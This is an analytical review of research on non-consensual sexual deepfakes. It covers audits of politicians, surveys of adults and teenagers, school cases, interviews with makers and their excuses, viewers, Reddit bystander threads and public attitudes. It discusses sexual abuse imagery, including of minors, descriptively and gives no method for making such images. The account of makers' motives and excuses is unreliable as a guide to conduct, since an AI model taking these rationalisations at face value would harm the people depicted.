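Website counts usually show who appears, but not out of how many people. Two audits from the German think tank Agora Digital avoid this problem by starting from complete lists of politicians.

In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) used Google's search tools to look for the names of 5,872 sitting members of the national parliaments of the 27 EU countries on 160 websites known for hosting sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. The search linked 138 women and nine men to such material, or about one woman in 14 and one man in 500. After Shultz adjusted for age, seniority, political leaning, likely migration background and national law, a woman's odds of being linked to the material were 33 times a man's. Women who were ministers or party leaders had higher predicted exposure than other women.

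Shultz tested the method by searching for 100 invented names. Seven matched real adult performers, and the others produced nothing. This suggests that the websites don't generate pages for any name a user enters. But seven in 100 is about the same rate as Shultz found among women members, so that finding depends on how well he excluded politicians who share a performer's name.

In September 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, ran a similar search for all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 200 websites. They describe 50 of them, 46 women and four men, as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That is about one in six women MEPs. Most of these cases did not involve an image that anyone could view at the time:

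| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| A manipulated sexual image that was online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page that links a nudification tool beside the member's biography or portrait | 22 |
| A page, source photographs or a forum request under the member's name | 11 |
| A search result whose content is gone or may never have existed | 37 |
| A search result from a website that authorities had removed | 26 |

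The rows add up to more than 50 because one member can appear in several. "Associated with" covers every row below the top one. A gateway page makes it easy to produce a fake nude of a politician, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made one. Some of the dead search results may exist only because a site used a well-known name to attract visitors. Others are left over from images that existed but were taken down.

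On the strict measure, eight of the 720 members (about 1%) had a live image, and all eight were women. In the national audit, eight of the nine men appeared only in search results that no longer led to anything, so the evidence for the men's cases is weaker than the total suggests. A stricter definition therefore lowers the count but does not make it less skewed towards women. Both audits could have missed images on unlisted websites, in private groups or without a name attached, so their counts are not upper limits.

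### Why men report more in surveys

In the ten-country survey, 1.6% of men and 0.7% of women said someone had made a deepfake video of them, and 1.6% of men and 0.8% of women said someone had threatened to share one. The three-country survey shows the same pattern with a wider gap. In a study of Australians aged 16 to 18, boys were also more likely than girls to be targets when AI was involved, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026).

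Surveys conflict with the website counts partly because they include acts that leave no public trace, such as showing a fake to one friend. The ten-country survey gives this some support, because the gap between men and women was smallest for posting or sending, the act closest to what a website audit can detect. For that act, 1.5% of men and 1.0% of women reported it, a difference that could be due to chance. But if this were the whole explanation, women would far outnumber men among people who report that someone posted an image, and they don't.

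Umbach and colleagues suggest another possibility, that extortionists seeking money may target men more often and may never publish the images. The ten-country survey also asked about sextortion, meaning threats to share intimate images unless the target pays or does something else. In Australia, 18.8% of men and 13.1% of women reported it, according to The New Daily (2024). Missing Perspectives' *'Sextortion'* reports that Henry thinks financial scams aimed at men may explain the difference.

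Someone who receives such a threat may not be depicted at all. In the three-country survey, 0.3% of respondents admitted threatening to share altered images that did not exist, according to Hedrih. Still, scams probably explain only part of the gap. In Australia, men's rate of sextortion was about 1.4 times women's. In the ten-country survey, men's rate was about twice women's for a deepfake threat and slightly more than twice for the making of a deepfake. The most common perpetrator of sextortion was also a current or former partner, according to RMIT University's *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*.

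False answers could account for the whole gap between men and women in the ten-country survey. Men reported making sexual deepfakes at a rate 0.9 percentage points higher than women, a gap that would appear if about one extra man in 110 falsely said he had, carelessly or as a joke. The gap in the three-country survey would require about one extra man in 16, which is harder to believe but possible in an online panel.

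Some patterns in the answers fit this explanation. In the three-country survey, men, younger people and people with disabilities were more likely to report being targets, and also more likely to say they had made or shared such images. In the ten-country survey, most people who admitted sextortion said they had also been victims of it. Respondents who tick "yes" to everything would produce both results, but so would real groups of friends or partners who do this to one another. Hedrih reports that people who admitted sharing deepfakes more often said the images showed men (56%) than women (41%), and that the most common reason they gave was that it was a joke. This supports the idea that men really are targets, although careless respondents could also have given those answers.

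Women may also be less likely to find out. If men mostly make fakes of women for their own pleasure and fakes of men to tease or threaten them, the men depicted will usually know and many of the women won't. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the three-country rates mean that 102 men and 38 women would report being affected. For the true numbers to be equal, nearly two thirds of the women affected would have to be unaware, which is conceivable. But to match the ratio in the audit of national parliaments, which found 138 women for every nine men, more than 1,500 women would have to be affected, which is impossible in a group of 1,000. Women's lack of awareness therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of evidence. Either most of the men's cases are threats and private images that never reach a public website, or many of the men's answers are false.

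The remaining explanation is that audits mostly cover famous people, while surveys mostly reach private ones. Fame does seem to matter, given the higher exposure of senior women politicians. But other evidence suggests that among private people, too, women are depicted more often. Nudification sites mostly specialise in undressing women, and Döring and Le report that people who describe their own cases on social media are predominantly women. However, women may be more willing to ask for help on social media, and a site's advertising doesn't show whose photographs its customers upload. Future surveys could narrow the possibilities by asking everyone who answers yes how they found out, whether they saw the image and who else saw it.

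## Sexual deepfakes among teenagers

Survey results differ even more for teenagers than for adults. In two American surveys less than four months apart, 6% and 36% of respondents said someone had made a sexual deepfake of them. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the researchers found respondents and what they asked.

### Four studies and their questions

The lower figure comes from Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in September and October 2024. It defined deepfake nudes as "realistic-looking nude photos or videos of a real person" and asked respondents whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes of you". Six per cent said yes, both in the whole sample and among the 724 respondents aged 13 to 17.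 A year later, 4% of 657 teenagers said yes to the same question, according to Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026). The drop is small enough to be due to chance.

The higher figure comes from *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026), a survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in January 2025. Of these, 36.3% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without permission, and 33.2% said someone had shared one. The questions covered general image generators and nudification tools, which the survey defined as software that "shows what individuals might look like without clothing". Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from "I have never done this" to "I have done this on a regular basis".

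Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families about technology, surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Asked whether they had "ever seen sexual content that you believed was AI-generated", 44% said yes. Such content could include fictional characters and people in revealing clothes, so the figure doesn't measure how many had seen a sexual deepfake. Of those who said yes, 11%, or about 5% of all respondents, said they had seen such content of themselves.

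In the same Common Sense Media survey, 8% said they had made AI sexual content. Of the 231 teenagers who had either made such content or knew someone who had, 63% said it showed themselves or people they knew. Because this group includes teenagers who only knew a maker, the 63% doesn't show how many makers depicted themselves or people they knew.

For *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (2026), Cubitt, Logos and colleagues surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. They asked whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone "to share sexual images of you without your consent", and whether an adult had asked them online to talk about sex or send sexual images. They asked anyone who said yes whether the incidents "involve the use of any AI", and put similar questions to respondents about their friends. Of the respondents,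 3.9% said that they or a friend had experienced an incident involving AI before age 18. This figure includes cases in which no one made a fake image, such as an adult using AI to disguise their voice.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Thorn, 2024 | Someone made a deepfake nude of the respondent | 6% |
| Thorn, 2025 | The same | 4% |
| Common Sense Media | The respondent has seen AI sexual content of themselves | about 5% |
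| Cubitt and colleagues | Someone shared a sexual image of the respondent, and AI was involved | about 1.7% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | The respondent or a friend experienced image sharing or an adult's sexual request, and AI was involved | 3.9% |
| Steel | Someone made a naked AI image of the respondent without permission | 36.3% |

### Why one survey found 6% and another 36%

Recruitment is one likely reason. Both surveys required a parent's or caregiver's consent, but Steel had to let parents read every question first. Of the 9,098 parents who saw the consent form, only 967 agreed. Steel notes that teenagers whose parents refused may use AI differently from those who took part.

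This seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true rate was 6%, about 546 of the 9,098 families had a teenager who had been the subject of a sexual deepfake. Since 202 respondents said yes, 37% of those teenagers would have had to end up in the final sample, compared with 4% of the others. Parents would have needed to be very good at identifying the affected teenagers, but only about half of those in Thorn's first survey had told a parent or another trusted family member.

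Some respondents to Steel's survey may also not have been the intended teenagers. Of the 936 people who agreed to continue, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although the panel company had drawn its sample from young people put forward by their parents. Steel removed these 264. The company's records may have been out of date, but parents or siblings may have filled in some of the surveys, and others who did so could have entered an eligible age and stayed in the sample.

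The wording probably matters too. Thorn asked about realistic images, while Steel's definition could include a crude edit made as a joke. Four of Steel's five answer options counted as a yes, so a teenager who clicked at random would report the experience 80% of the time. The options also began with "I have", which is confusing when the question is about something another person did. But Steel based the wording on earlier research to make embarrassing answers easier to give, and an option such as "once or twice" may pick up true cases that a yes-or-no question misses.

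Differences in what counted as AI don't help to explain why Thorn's figure was lower than Steel's. Thorn asked about "technology", and some of the makers in its sample named ordinary photo-editing software. Its question was broader than Steel's in this respect, which should have raised Thorn's figure.

Both the 6% and the 36% refer to respondents' own experience. Questions about friends usually give higher figures, because one affected pupil may have many friends. In Thorn's first survey, 13% personally knew someone who had been a target before turning 18, about twice the share who had been targets themselves. In Australia, about 2.2% reported an AI incident of their own, or 3.9% when friends' experiences were included. The Australian "one in 25" includes friends' experiences, so it shouldn't be compared directly with Thorn's 6%.

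Other percentages in Steel's survey also seem too high. Fifty-five per cent said they had used a nudification tool on a picture of themselves, and 44% said they had shared the result. In Thorn's survey, only 13% of teenagers had ever sent anyone a sexual photo or video of themselves. It is hard to believe that more than three times as many share artificial nudes of themselves as share sexual images of any kind. Steel also found no significant difference between teenagers who answered alone and the 20% who had a parent present, though teenagers would probably admit less in front of a parent. Careless answering would explain both results, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest difference between the two groups.

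Thorn's surveys are the best evidence on how many American teenagers believe someone has made a sexual deepfake of them. Thorn asked respondents one plain question about their own experience and got similar answers from two separate samples. Common Sense Media's figure of 5% is close to Thorn's, although it includes images that teenagers made of themselves and excludes images they have never seen.

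The Australian study is the strongest on sharing. It has the largest sample, its main questions come from a validated questionnaire, and it counted "I don't know" as a no when asking about AI. Its figure of 1.7% is probably too low, partly because some teenagers may not think of a fake as an image "of" them.

Even these figures are uncertain, because Thorn and Cubitt et al. used online panels rather than random samples, and a few false answers can distort a rate this low, as in the adult surveys. But Steel's 36% is too far from the other results to use as a national estimate unless another study finds a similar rate.

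Boys report being depicted at least as often as girls. In Thorn's first survey, 7% of boys and 5% of girls said they had been depicted, and in the second, 5% and 2% did. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation "disproportionately targeted boys", but they found too few cases to show that boys are at greater risk. Among teenagers whose sexual images someone had shared, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls said AI was involved. Because more girls than boys had had images shared, this amounts to about 1.9% of all boys (roughly 18) and 1.5% of all girls (roughly 13).

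### How a school case unfolds

Most cases in the news are about girls. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* describes a map of 88 reported school cases in 28 countries. The true number of children targeted is higher than 640, since many of the news articles gave no figure. Indicator also cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million affected children in 11 countries. If that is roughly right, almost none of the cases become public, and those that do may not be typical.

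In the reported cases, the makers and the people depicted usually know each other. According to Common Sense Media, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudification tool on social media photographs of more than 30 female classmates in October 2023. The school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the boys responsible.

Only 24 people in Thorn's first survey said they had made a sexual deepfake of someone else. Their reasons included curiosity, sexual arousal, a dare and revenge on bullies. About 65% had shared what they made, most often with people at their school or people they knew only online. 26% had shown it to the person depicted, and 27% had shown it to nobody. These percentages are only a rough guide because the group is so small.

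These images spread mostly through channels that adults don't see. Common Sense Media asked 341 teenagers who had shared AI sexual content, or knew someone who had, how it spread among teenagers they knew. The most common answers were disappearing social media posts (55%), private group chats (48%) and direct messages (45%), and 37% said people shared it during conversations at school. Some of this content showed celebrities or fictional characters, so images of classmates may spread differently.

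Several people in the same group of friends may be affected. In the Australian study, about 30% of those who knew of a friend's AI-related incident had also experienced one, though the true figure could be anywhere from 16% to 44%. This overlap is consistent with cases in which a boy makes images of many girls in his year.

Adults often find out late or not at all. In Thorn's first survey, 72% of teenagers who had not been targets expected they would tell a parent or trusted family member if it happened to them. Of the 45 who had been targets, only 48% did so, and 34% reported the person to their school. In the Australian study, 35.4% of those who had experienced any form of online sexual victimisation had told no other person, though some of them had told a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's survey, 59% of teenagers said they would be more likely to tell an adult about AI sexual content if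 they knew the adult would understand, and 53% if they knew the adult wouldn't blame them.

Schools are often unprepared. Sixty per cent of teachers in an earlier survey had not heard of their school or district giving staff any policy on real or fake intimate images, according to 404 Media's *Schools are failing to protect students from non consensual deepfakes report shows*. A Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima found that many schools still had no policy on deepfakes, though they told students not to use AI to cheat. A school's response can also make things worse for the person depicted. Common Sense Media describes a Louisiana middle school that expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making nude images of her and her friends.

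### What teenagers think and what they change

Most teenagers think sexual deepfakes are harmful. Thorn asked whether deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown, and 84% said yes, 9% no and 7% that it depends. When asked to explain why in their own words, those who said yes most often mentioned emotional effects (31%), damage to the person's reputation (30%) and people believing the images are real (25%). Only 16% mentioned privacy.

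Many of these reasons depend on other people seeing the image or being fooled by it. Among the doubters, 40% said they would be more likely to see harm if viewers thought the image was real. One 16-year-old girl wrote that the panic and fear would go away once everyone knew it was a deepfake. These answers are closer to the older view of deepfakes as deception than to the view that they are wrong mainly because the person shown did not consent.

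In Common Sense Media's survey, 82% of teenagers who had seen AI sexual content thought that making such content of someone without permission should be illegal. Girls were more likely than boys to agree strongly (72% compared with 57%).

In the same group, 23% agreed that AI sexual content is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". Fowler, in *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*, calls this the misconception that parents most need to address. But someone could agree with the statement and still think that a fake nude of a classmate does serious harm, because the statement was about AI sexual content in general, and three quarters of this group had seen AI content featuring fictional characters.

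The share of teenagers counted as worried about deepfakes depends on the threshold researchers use. Common Sense Media reports that 67% were at least "somewhat" worried about someone depicting them in a deepfake without their consent. In Australia, 33.9% were at least "moderately" worried about a fake image of themselves or someone they cared about, and only about 15% were very or extremely worried. Girls worried more than boys in both surveys, though the difference at the highest levels of worry in Australia could be due to chance.

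Some teenagers have changed what they do online. Among the two thirds in Common Sense Media's survey who were worried, 38% said they had become more careful about what they posted and 30% had made their accounts private. 23% posted pictures of themselves less often, 14% had stopped posting them completely and 9% had deleted accounts. About one in 11 of all the teenagers surveyed had stopped posting pictures of themselves because of this worry. Some of these steps may reduce the risk, but a classmate can still use a yearbook portrait or take a new photograph.

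### Harm to the children depicted

The best evidence of harm comes from individual cases. Fowler describes a case in Iowa in which boys put pictures of about 50 classmates through an undressing website. One of those classmates found the boys' glances in the hallways so disturbing that she eventually moved to online school. Pupils may find it harder than adults to avoid the person who made an image, because they may have to sit in the same classroom every day.

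According to Common Sense Media, a 2025 report by the Children's Commissioner for England includes accounts of anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts among people depicted in sexual deepfakes. These accounts show that the effects can be severe, but not how common severe effects are.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) reviews seven kinds of known or potential harm. It covers more than sexual deepfakes because it includes images of children who don't exist. Three of the seven harms directly affect real children: creating images of them, using such images for grooming or extortion, and abuse by other young people. According to the review, offenders also make new images of children who survived earlier abuse, so the abuse can continue after a child has reached safety.

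Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite an analysis of reports of financial sextortion involving children. Among the reports with identifiable tactics, 11% involved fabricated sexual images. This shows that offenders use fakes to threaten children, but not how many children receive such threats. Much of the review's other evidence comes from reports by companies and charities, position papers, news stories and arguments made before current image generators existed. The review makes a good case that these harms are plausible, but it doesn't measure how common or severe they are.

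None of the four surveys reports whether depicted teenagers have worse mental health than their classmates. Even if one found that they do, the difference might have existed before the images were made, since bullies may choose pupils who are already isolated or unhappy. To learn whether the images worsen mental health, researchers would need to follow the same teenagers over time, starting before anyone made an image of them. Without such studies, nobody knows what share of depicted teenagers suffer lasting harm, whether a fake does less harm than a real image, or how much a quick response from a school helps.

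## What makers, viewers and bystanders say

Few of the young people in Thorn's survey said they had made a sexual deepfake of someone else, but in surveys of adults, several hundred people have admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share one.

### How many adults make or share them, and why

In the three-country survey by RMIT University and Google, 3.2% of adults said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake since they turned 18, according to Hedrih. The rate was 6.1% in the United Kingdom, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The overall rate is lower than the average of the three, probably because the researchers weighted the countries by population. Another 1.4% said they had done the same with images altered without AI, and 0.5% weren't sure whether AI was involved.

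The ten-country survey of 2023 gave a lower figure, 1.8%, according to the Google Research publications page of its lead researcher, Rebecca Umbach. The 2022 survey by Flynn, Powell and colleagues gave a higher one, 7.6%, according to *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026). The 2022 survey counted any digital alteration. Adding the non-AI and unsure groups to the 3.2% gives about 5%, which is closer to the 2022 result.

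Men, younger people, people with disabilities and non-white respondents were more likely to admit to one of the three acts. Less educated people also seemed more likely to, but that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, and the racial gap in the United Kingdom did too. Respondents who answered carelessly or kept quiet could distort these figures, as they could the rates for people depicted.

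Respondents who had made sexual deepfakes most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who had shared them most often said it was for fun or a joke. But 22% of makers and 26% of sharers wanted to destroy the reputation of the person depicted, and 12% of makers and 20% of sharers did it for money. The country rates imply that only about 290 respondents had done any of the three acts, so the makers who did it for money number at most about 35.

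Joking and malice can also overlap. Someone who sends a fake nude to a group chat for fun may know it will humiliate the person shown, and may still call it a joke in a questionnaire. Respondents most often targeted a current or former sexual partner, which makes it harder to accept every claim of harmless fun.

### Interviews with ten makers

Flynn and colleagues interviewed 25 Australians in June 2024. Ten had made or shared sexual deepfakes, and 15 had been depicted in them or threatened with them. A recruitment company invited people from its research database, 33 of whom said they qualified. The interviews were audio calls lasting 48 minutes on average. Where possible, the team matched interviewers and participants by gender, because men in its earlier research had told male interviewers more about the harm they had done.

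Eight of the ten makers were men. They were 22 to 53 years old, with an average age of about 37. All ten had made and shared deepfake images, so their accounts can't show what motivates people who make such images but don't share them. Seven had also committed image-based sexual abuse using real images.

Several makers said they were curious about what the tools could do. One described "a little God like buzz" on finding they could create such a thing. Curiosity was especially common among those over 35, who had grown up without this technology. Flynn and colleagues doubt that curiosity was often the whole explanation, since every maker shared the result.

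The makers who set out to hurt someone targeted former partners. One man, who saw himself as the injured party after his relationship with a female employee ended, sent altered images of her to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. Another, who also saw himself as the injured party, set up dating profiles in the name of a man who had left him and put fake sexual images in the profiles' private folders.

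Friends' approval was another common motive. One man made images of male friends having sex with other men to tease them at their stag nights. Another made fakes of a friend whom the group already teased for "acting a bit gay". A third shared fakes as well as real nude pictures of women he had slept with, and nobody told him not to. He said his friends praised the real pictures as trophies and the fakes for the skill they showed.

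Flynn and colleagues connect these accounts to male peer support theory, which holds that some men come to see the abuse of women as normal because their friends encourage it. In Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn says some young men encourage the practice to bond or gain status. Given the makers' average age, the interviews support the claim about friends better than the claim about young men.

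None of the makers mentioned money as a motive, but four of the people depicted had met someone online and then received a demand for payment. The makers in the study probably don't represent professional extortionists, who are unlikely to volunteer for a university interview.

Sexual pleasure is also missing from the main motives that Flynn and colleagues identified, which is odd for images of this kind. It does appear in *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (Mink, Qin and Redmiles, 2026), a study based on interviews with 28 people who make sexual content with AI. The researchers looked for participants in online communities that forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, but three participants said they had made such images. One was bored with ordinary pornography and wanted to try something new. Another participant described a friend who made images of people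 he knew, and said that generating a picture was the "next best thing" when a crush wasn't interested.

### How makers excuse themselves

Many of the Australian makers accepted that sexual deepfakes can be harmful but didn't think their own were. One said such an image might compromise some people, but that his case was "quite funny". The man who had mocked his friend for seeming gay distinguished malicious fakes that look real from obvious jokes, and put his own in the second group.

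To explain this, Flynn and colleagues use a criminological theory from the 1950s about "techniques of neutralisation". According to the theory, people who break a rule they broadly accept avoid guilt by claiming that they weren't responsible, that nobody was hurt, that the victim deserved it, that their critics are the real problem, or that they were serving a higher purpose, such as loyalty to friends. The makers used most of these excuses. They seldom attacked their critics, although some thought it was oversensitive to call what they had done abuse.

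Some makers blamed the technology, according to Flynn and colleagues, who treat remarks about how easy the tools were to use as a way of shifting responsibility. Flynn repeats this in the Monash University summary. The quoted remarks are weaker evidence than the rest, because a person can call a tool easy without meaning it as an excuse. One man, for example, said he was surprised by how simple it was and found it "quite scary".

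Blaming the person depicted was easier to recognise. One man belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated pictures of a member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site where many people sell sexual images. A couple of members objected, but most agreed that the pictures were "fair game" because she had put them online herself. The man called the editing immature but not harmful, and said that the group hadn't really cared about her side. The man who set up the false dating profiles said that his target, an ex-partner, had cheated on him and deserved to be punished.

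Some makers described the images in more respectable terms. The man who sent them to workplace groups called them "art" and talked about the reactions they got. Mink and colleagues heard similar reasoning. The participant whose friend made images of people he knew thought they were acceptable because they were anime-style, though photorealistic ones "could be a little creepy". Another participant was paid to build a model that could generate pictures of a particular person, but didn't know who the person was and never asked what the client did with the model. A third, who tested AI systems for weaknesses professionally, claimed to post sexual images of real people as a warning that the models were unsafe. The posts usually gave little more than the model's name, so people who came across them would have seen the images without the warning.

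None of the three makers in that study said they wanted to hurt anyone, and none talked about harm to the people depicted. One admitted making the images but later tried to deny having said so. Other members of the same communities had refused to take part. A developer of an AI image tool said users asked for an undressing feature more than any other, and that these requests were always refused. Another participant had turned down paid requests for sexual images of real people, including a relative of the customer.

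It isn't clear whether these excuses came before or after the acts. If a man tells himself in advance that nobody will be hurt, a campaign that changes his mind might stop him, but it would probably do less if he thinks of the excuse only when an interviewer asks. People in the Australian interviews may also have been guarded, because the government was then debating a law against sharing sexual deepfakes.

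### Viewers

Far more people admit to viewing sexual deepfakes than to making them. In the three-country survey, 18% of respondents (29% of men and 8% of women) said they had deliberately viewed one, according to Hedrih. Younger people, LGBTQ+ people, non-white respondents and people with disabilities were also more likely to have done so. The most common reason was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification and amusement.

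Men more often said the images amused or aroused them. Women were much more likely to feel empathy for the person depicted, sadness about the world or disgust with the maker. The researchers conclude that viewing seems to have become normal. That may be true in some groups, but 71% of men and 92% of women did not report viewing any, and the 18% who did include people who looked only once. Viewers would also not have counted fakes they took for real pictures.

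Viewers rarely have to defend themselves in public. Brandon Ewing, an American who broadcasts on the streaming site Twitch as Atrioc, was an exception. In January 2023 he accidentally showed his audience a browser tab open to a website offering sexual deepfakes of female streamers, some of whom he knew. He apologised in tears and said he had been curious. One of the women learned from the news that the site had images of her. Another broadcast her distress and asked people to stop spreading the pictures.

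The streamers' audiences disagreed about how serious this was. Some dismissed the women's distress because the images were fake, or thought such things came with being famous online. Others replied that the women had never agreed to appear in pornography, and that Ewing had looked at images of people he worked alongside and would meet again. Ewing had not made the images, so much of the argument was about whether looking at them was wrong in itself.

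### Bystanders and the replies on Reddit

In this research, a bystander is someone who learns about a sexual deepfake without taking part in making or sharing it. Döring and Le note that some bystanders try to help, while others blame the person depicted and defend the maker. Many bystanders ask strangers online what to do.

People also used Reddit to seek help with other kinds of image-based sexual abuse. A 2024 study listed by Google Research identified more than 100,000 such posts in relationship and advice communities, and found that other users offered technical, emotional and relationship advice. An earlier study by Döring, Le and a third researcher covered 390 posts about experiences with AI pornography. Nearly 30% described a specific deepfake case, and some came from women who had discovered that their partners were making images of people they knew.

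Le and Döring then looked for discussions of specific cases, using 13 search terms in December 2024 and February 2025. They found 134 threads in 54 Reddit communities. Bystanders started 45.5% of the threads, people depicted in the deepfakes 32.1%, and makers 22.4%. Eighty-five of the opening posts dated from 2024 and only 15 from before 2023. The increase fits the spread of easier tools, but older posts may also have been deleted or been harder to find.

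Bystanders usually described how they had found the images and asked how to respond. Many asked whether they should end a relationship, confront the maker or tell the women depicted. In 54 of the 134 posts, the bystander was the maker's current or former partner. The people depicted wanted emotional support and practical help, and often began by saying who had made the images. Makers tended to open with a confession, but wanted different things from readers. One asked whether he was still a decent person, while another mainly wrote about how exciting he found it.

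The opening posts described the person depicted as a woman in 85.8% of cases and the maker as a man in 81.3%. In half of the posts, the maker was a current or former friend or acquaintance of the person depicted, and in 27.6% the maker was a stranger. In the three-country survey, according to Xinhua, men were depicted more often than women. The difference may arise because men whose friends make fakes of them as a joke seldom ask strangers for advice about it.

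To study the replies, Le and Döring sorted the threads into seven types and analysed the comments on one thread of each type, 269 comments in total. From the threads that best represented each type, they generally chose the one with the most comments.

| Who started the thread | What had happened | Common replies |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | He felt guilty about making images of someone he liked | Sympathy, praise for his remorse, advice on becoming a better person |
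| Maker | He was excited by making images of female friends and felt addicted to it | Questions about the tools, and instructions |
| Woman depicted | Strangers were circulating fake nudes of her | Advice on police and privacy, sympathy, guesses about who was responsible |
| Woman depicted | Her partner had secretly made images of her | Advice to leave him or get legal help, and some defence of him |
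| Bystander | Her partner had made images of women he knew | Advice to leave him, condemnation of him, sympathy |
| Bystander | His brother had images of women they both knew | Advice to report or confront the brother, condemnation of him |
| Bystander | His cousin had paid blackmailers who had fake videos of him | Advice to cut off contact, and doubts about his story |

Most people who asked for help received some. But a smaller group of commenters defended the man who had made images of his partner. Some thought it wasn't wrong because the two were already intimate, and others called it technical curiosity. In the blackmail thread, some commenters suspected the videos were real and the cousin was using AI as a cover story, because they couldn't see why he would panic over a fake.

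The two makers' threads differed most. Commenters comforted the man who felt guilty, while many who replied to the excited man asked which tool he used, and a few explained how to get similar results. Le and Döring take this as a sign that making such images has become normal for some people. However, the threads may have attracted different readers. The 54 communities ranged from legal and relationship advice to pornography, and readers of a pornography forum would probably be more interested in the tools, whatever the maker said about his feelings. Le and Döring also did not count the types of reply across all 134 threads, so the balance between support, condemnation and playing down is unknown.

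Nobody can check whether the stories are true. Le and Döring did not screen the posts for trolling, role-play or invention, and they acknowledge that fabricated posts may have made the accounts look more extreme. Choosing popular threads may have had the same effect.

Even so, in five of the seven threads the maker had acted mainly for sexual pleasure, a motive largely missing from the Australian interviews, and often alongside what he or his partner described as a pornography addiction. People may find it easier to tell an interviewer that they were curious about technology than that they wanted sexual pleasure. The two studies also reached different kinds of makers. All ten of the Australians had shared their images, whereas several of the men on Reddit had kept theirs private until a partner or brother found them on a computer.

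## What the public thinks of making, sharing and watching

In surveys, most adults condemn sexual deepfakes. They object most to sharing them, slightly less to making them, and much less to seeking out ones that someone else made.

Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, gave the three-country survey's 7,231 respondents invented cases that varied who was depicted and what the maker did with the image. Respondents strongly condemned the images overall, but thought an image made only for personal use was less unacceptable than one meant for distribution. They were not very familiar with the technology. Umbach and colleagues report that respondents in the ten-country survey also considered sexual deepfakes harmful, although most had barely heard of them.

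In their earlier survey of 315 Americans, Brigham and colleagues measured objections to making, sharing and seeking out deepfake videos in 18 cases. In the median case, 89.5% of respondents called making the video somewhat or totally unacceptable. About 94% said the same of sharing it privately, posting it publicly or passing it on, but only 52.8% objected to seeking it out. Twelve of the cases did not involve a sexual act, so these figures probably understate the objection to sexual deepfakes. In each of the six sexual cases, at least 82% objected to making the video. For sexual videos too, respondents objected less to seeking one out than to making one.

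Those percentages combine "somewhat" and "totally" unacceptable, which hides some differences. Brigham and colleagues also used the full five-point scale to compare the odds of a more accepting answer. The odds were about half as high for sharing a video privately as for making one, and a quarter as high for posting it publicly. The odds for seeking one out were more than five times those for making one.

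Respondents explained only their views on making the videos, so the study doesn't show why they were more lenient toward people who search for them. They may have thought that searching does no further harm, or that people who search don't know the woman in the video never consented.

### How one changed detail shifts a judgment

In three of the cases, an intimate partner has used AI to make a video of the respondent for entertainment, and the respondent doesn't know the video exists. These cases differ only in whether the video shows the respondent playing a sport, saying something or performing a sexual act. Respondents received their cases at random, so if the ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the changed words must be the cause.

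Making the video was unacceptable to 32% of people who read about the sport, 45% of those who read about the speech and at least 82% of those who read about the sexual act. With only about 50 ratings per case, the difference between the sport and the speech could be due to chance, but the difference between the sport and the sexual act is far too large for that.

Respondents most often objected because of the lack of consent, but that does not fully explain their answers. The partner had no consent in any of the three cases, yet two thirds of respondents did not object to the sports video. People seem to care much more about consent when the content is sexual. Some said that a sexual video would damage their reputation, and a few said that it would violate their body even though the body in the video was artificial.

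### Who made it, of whom and why

Brigham and colleagues found that respondents were more accepting of a video made by a partner than of one made by a stranger, but this depended on the maker's purpose. If the purpose was sexual pleasure, the odds of a more accepting answer were about five times as high for a partner as for a stranger. If the maker wanted to harm them, respondents were no more accepting of a video made by a partner.

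Some respondents thought that an intimate relationship already allowed a partner to make a sexual video of them, and a few said they would be flattered. Others thought a partner's video was worse because it betrayed their trust. One respondent accepted a partner's video "as long as it doesn't get shared". Another disliked the idea of a stranger making one but compared it to fantasies and drawings, which nobody can prevent. Philosophers have made the same comparison when arguing about private images.

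Henry and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about partners, since their respondents thought it worse to target an intimate partner than a celebrity. But the questions differed. Brigham's respondents imagined a video of themselves and may have pictured a partner they trusted, whereas Henry's respondents judged what someone had done to another person. Henry's comparison also can't separate the effect of the target being famous from the effect of the target being a stranger, because a celebrity is usually a stranger to the maker.

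Brigham and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Fido and colleagues in which people considered sexual deepfakes of celebrities less harmful and less criminal than those of other people, especially if the celebrity was a man. Sexual deepfakes of celebrities also tend to circulate most widely.

Brigham's respondents were more accepting of someone who made a video for sexual pleasure than of someone who made it to cause harm, but they no longer distinguished clearly between these purposes once the maker shared the video. They found entertainment more acceptable than harm at every stage, though partly because the cases included videos of people playing sport.

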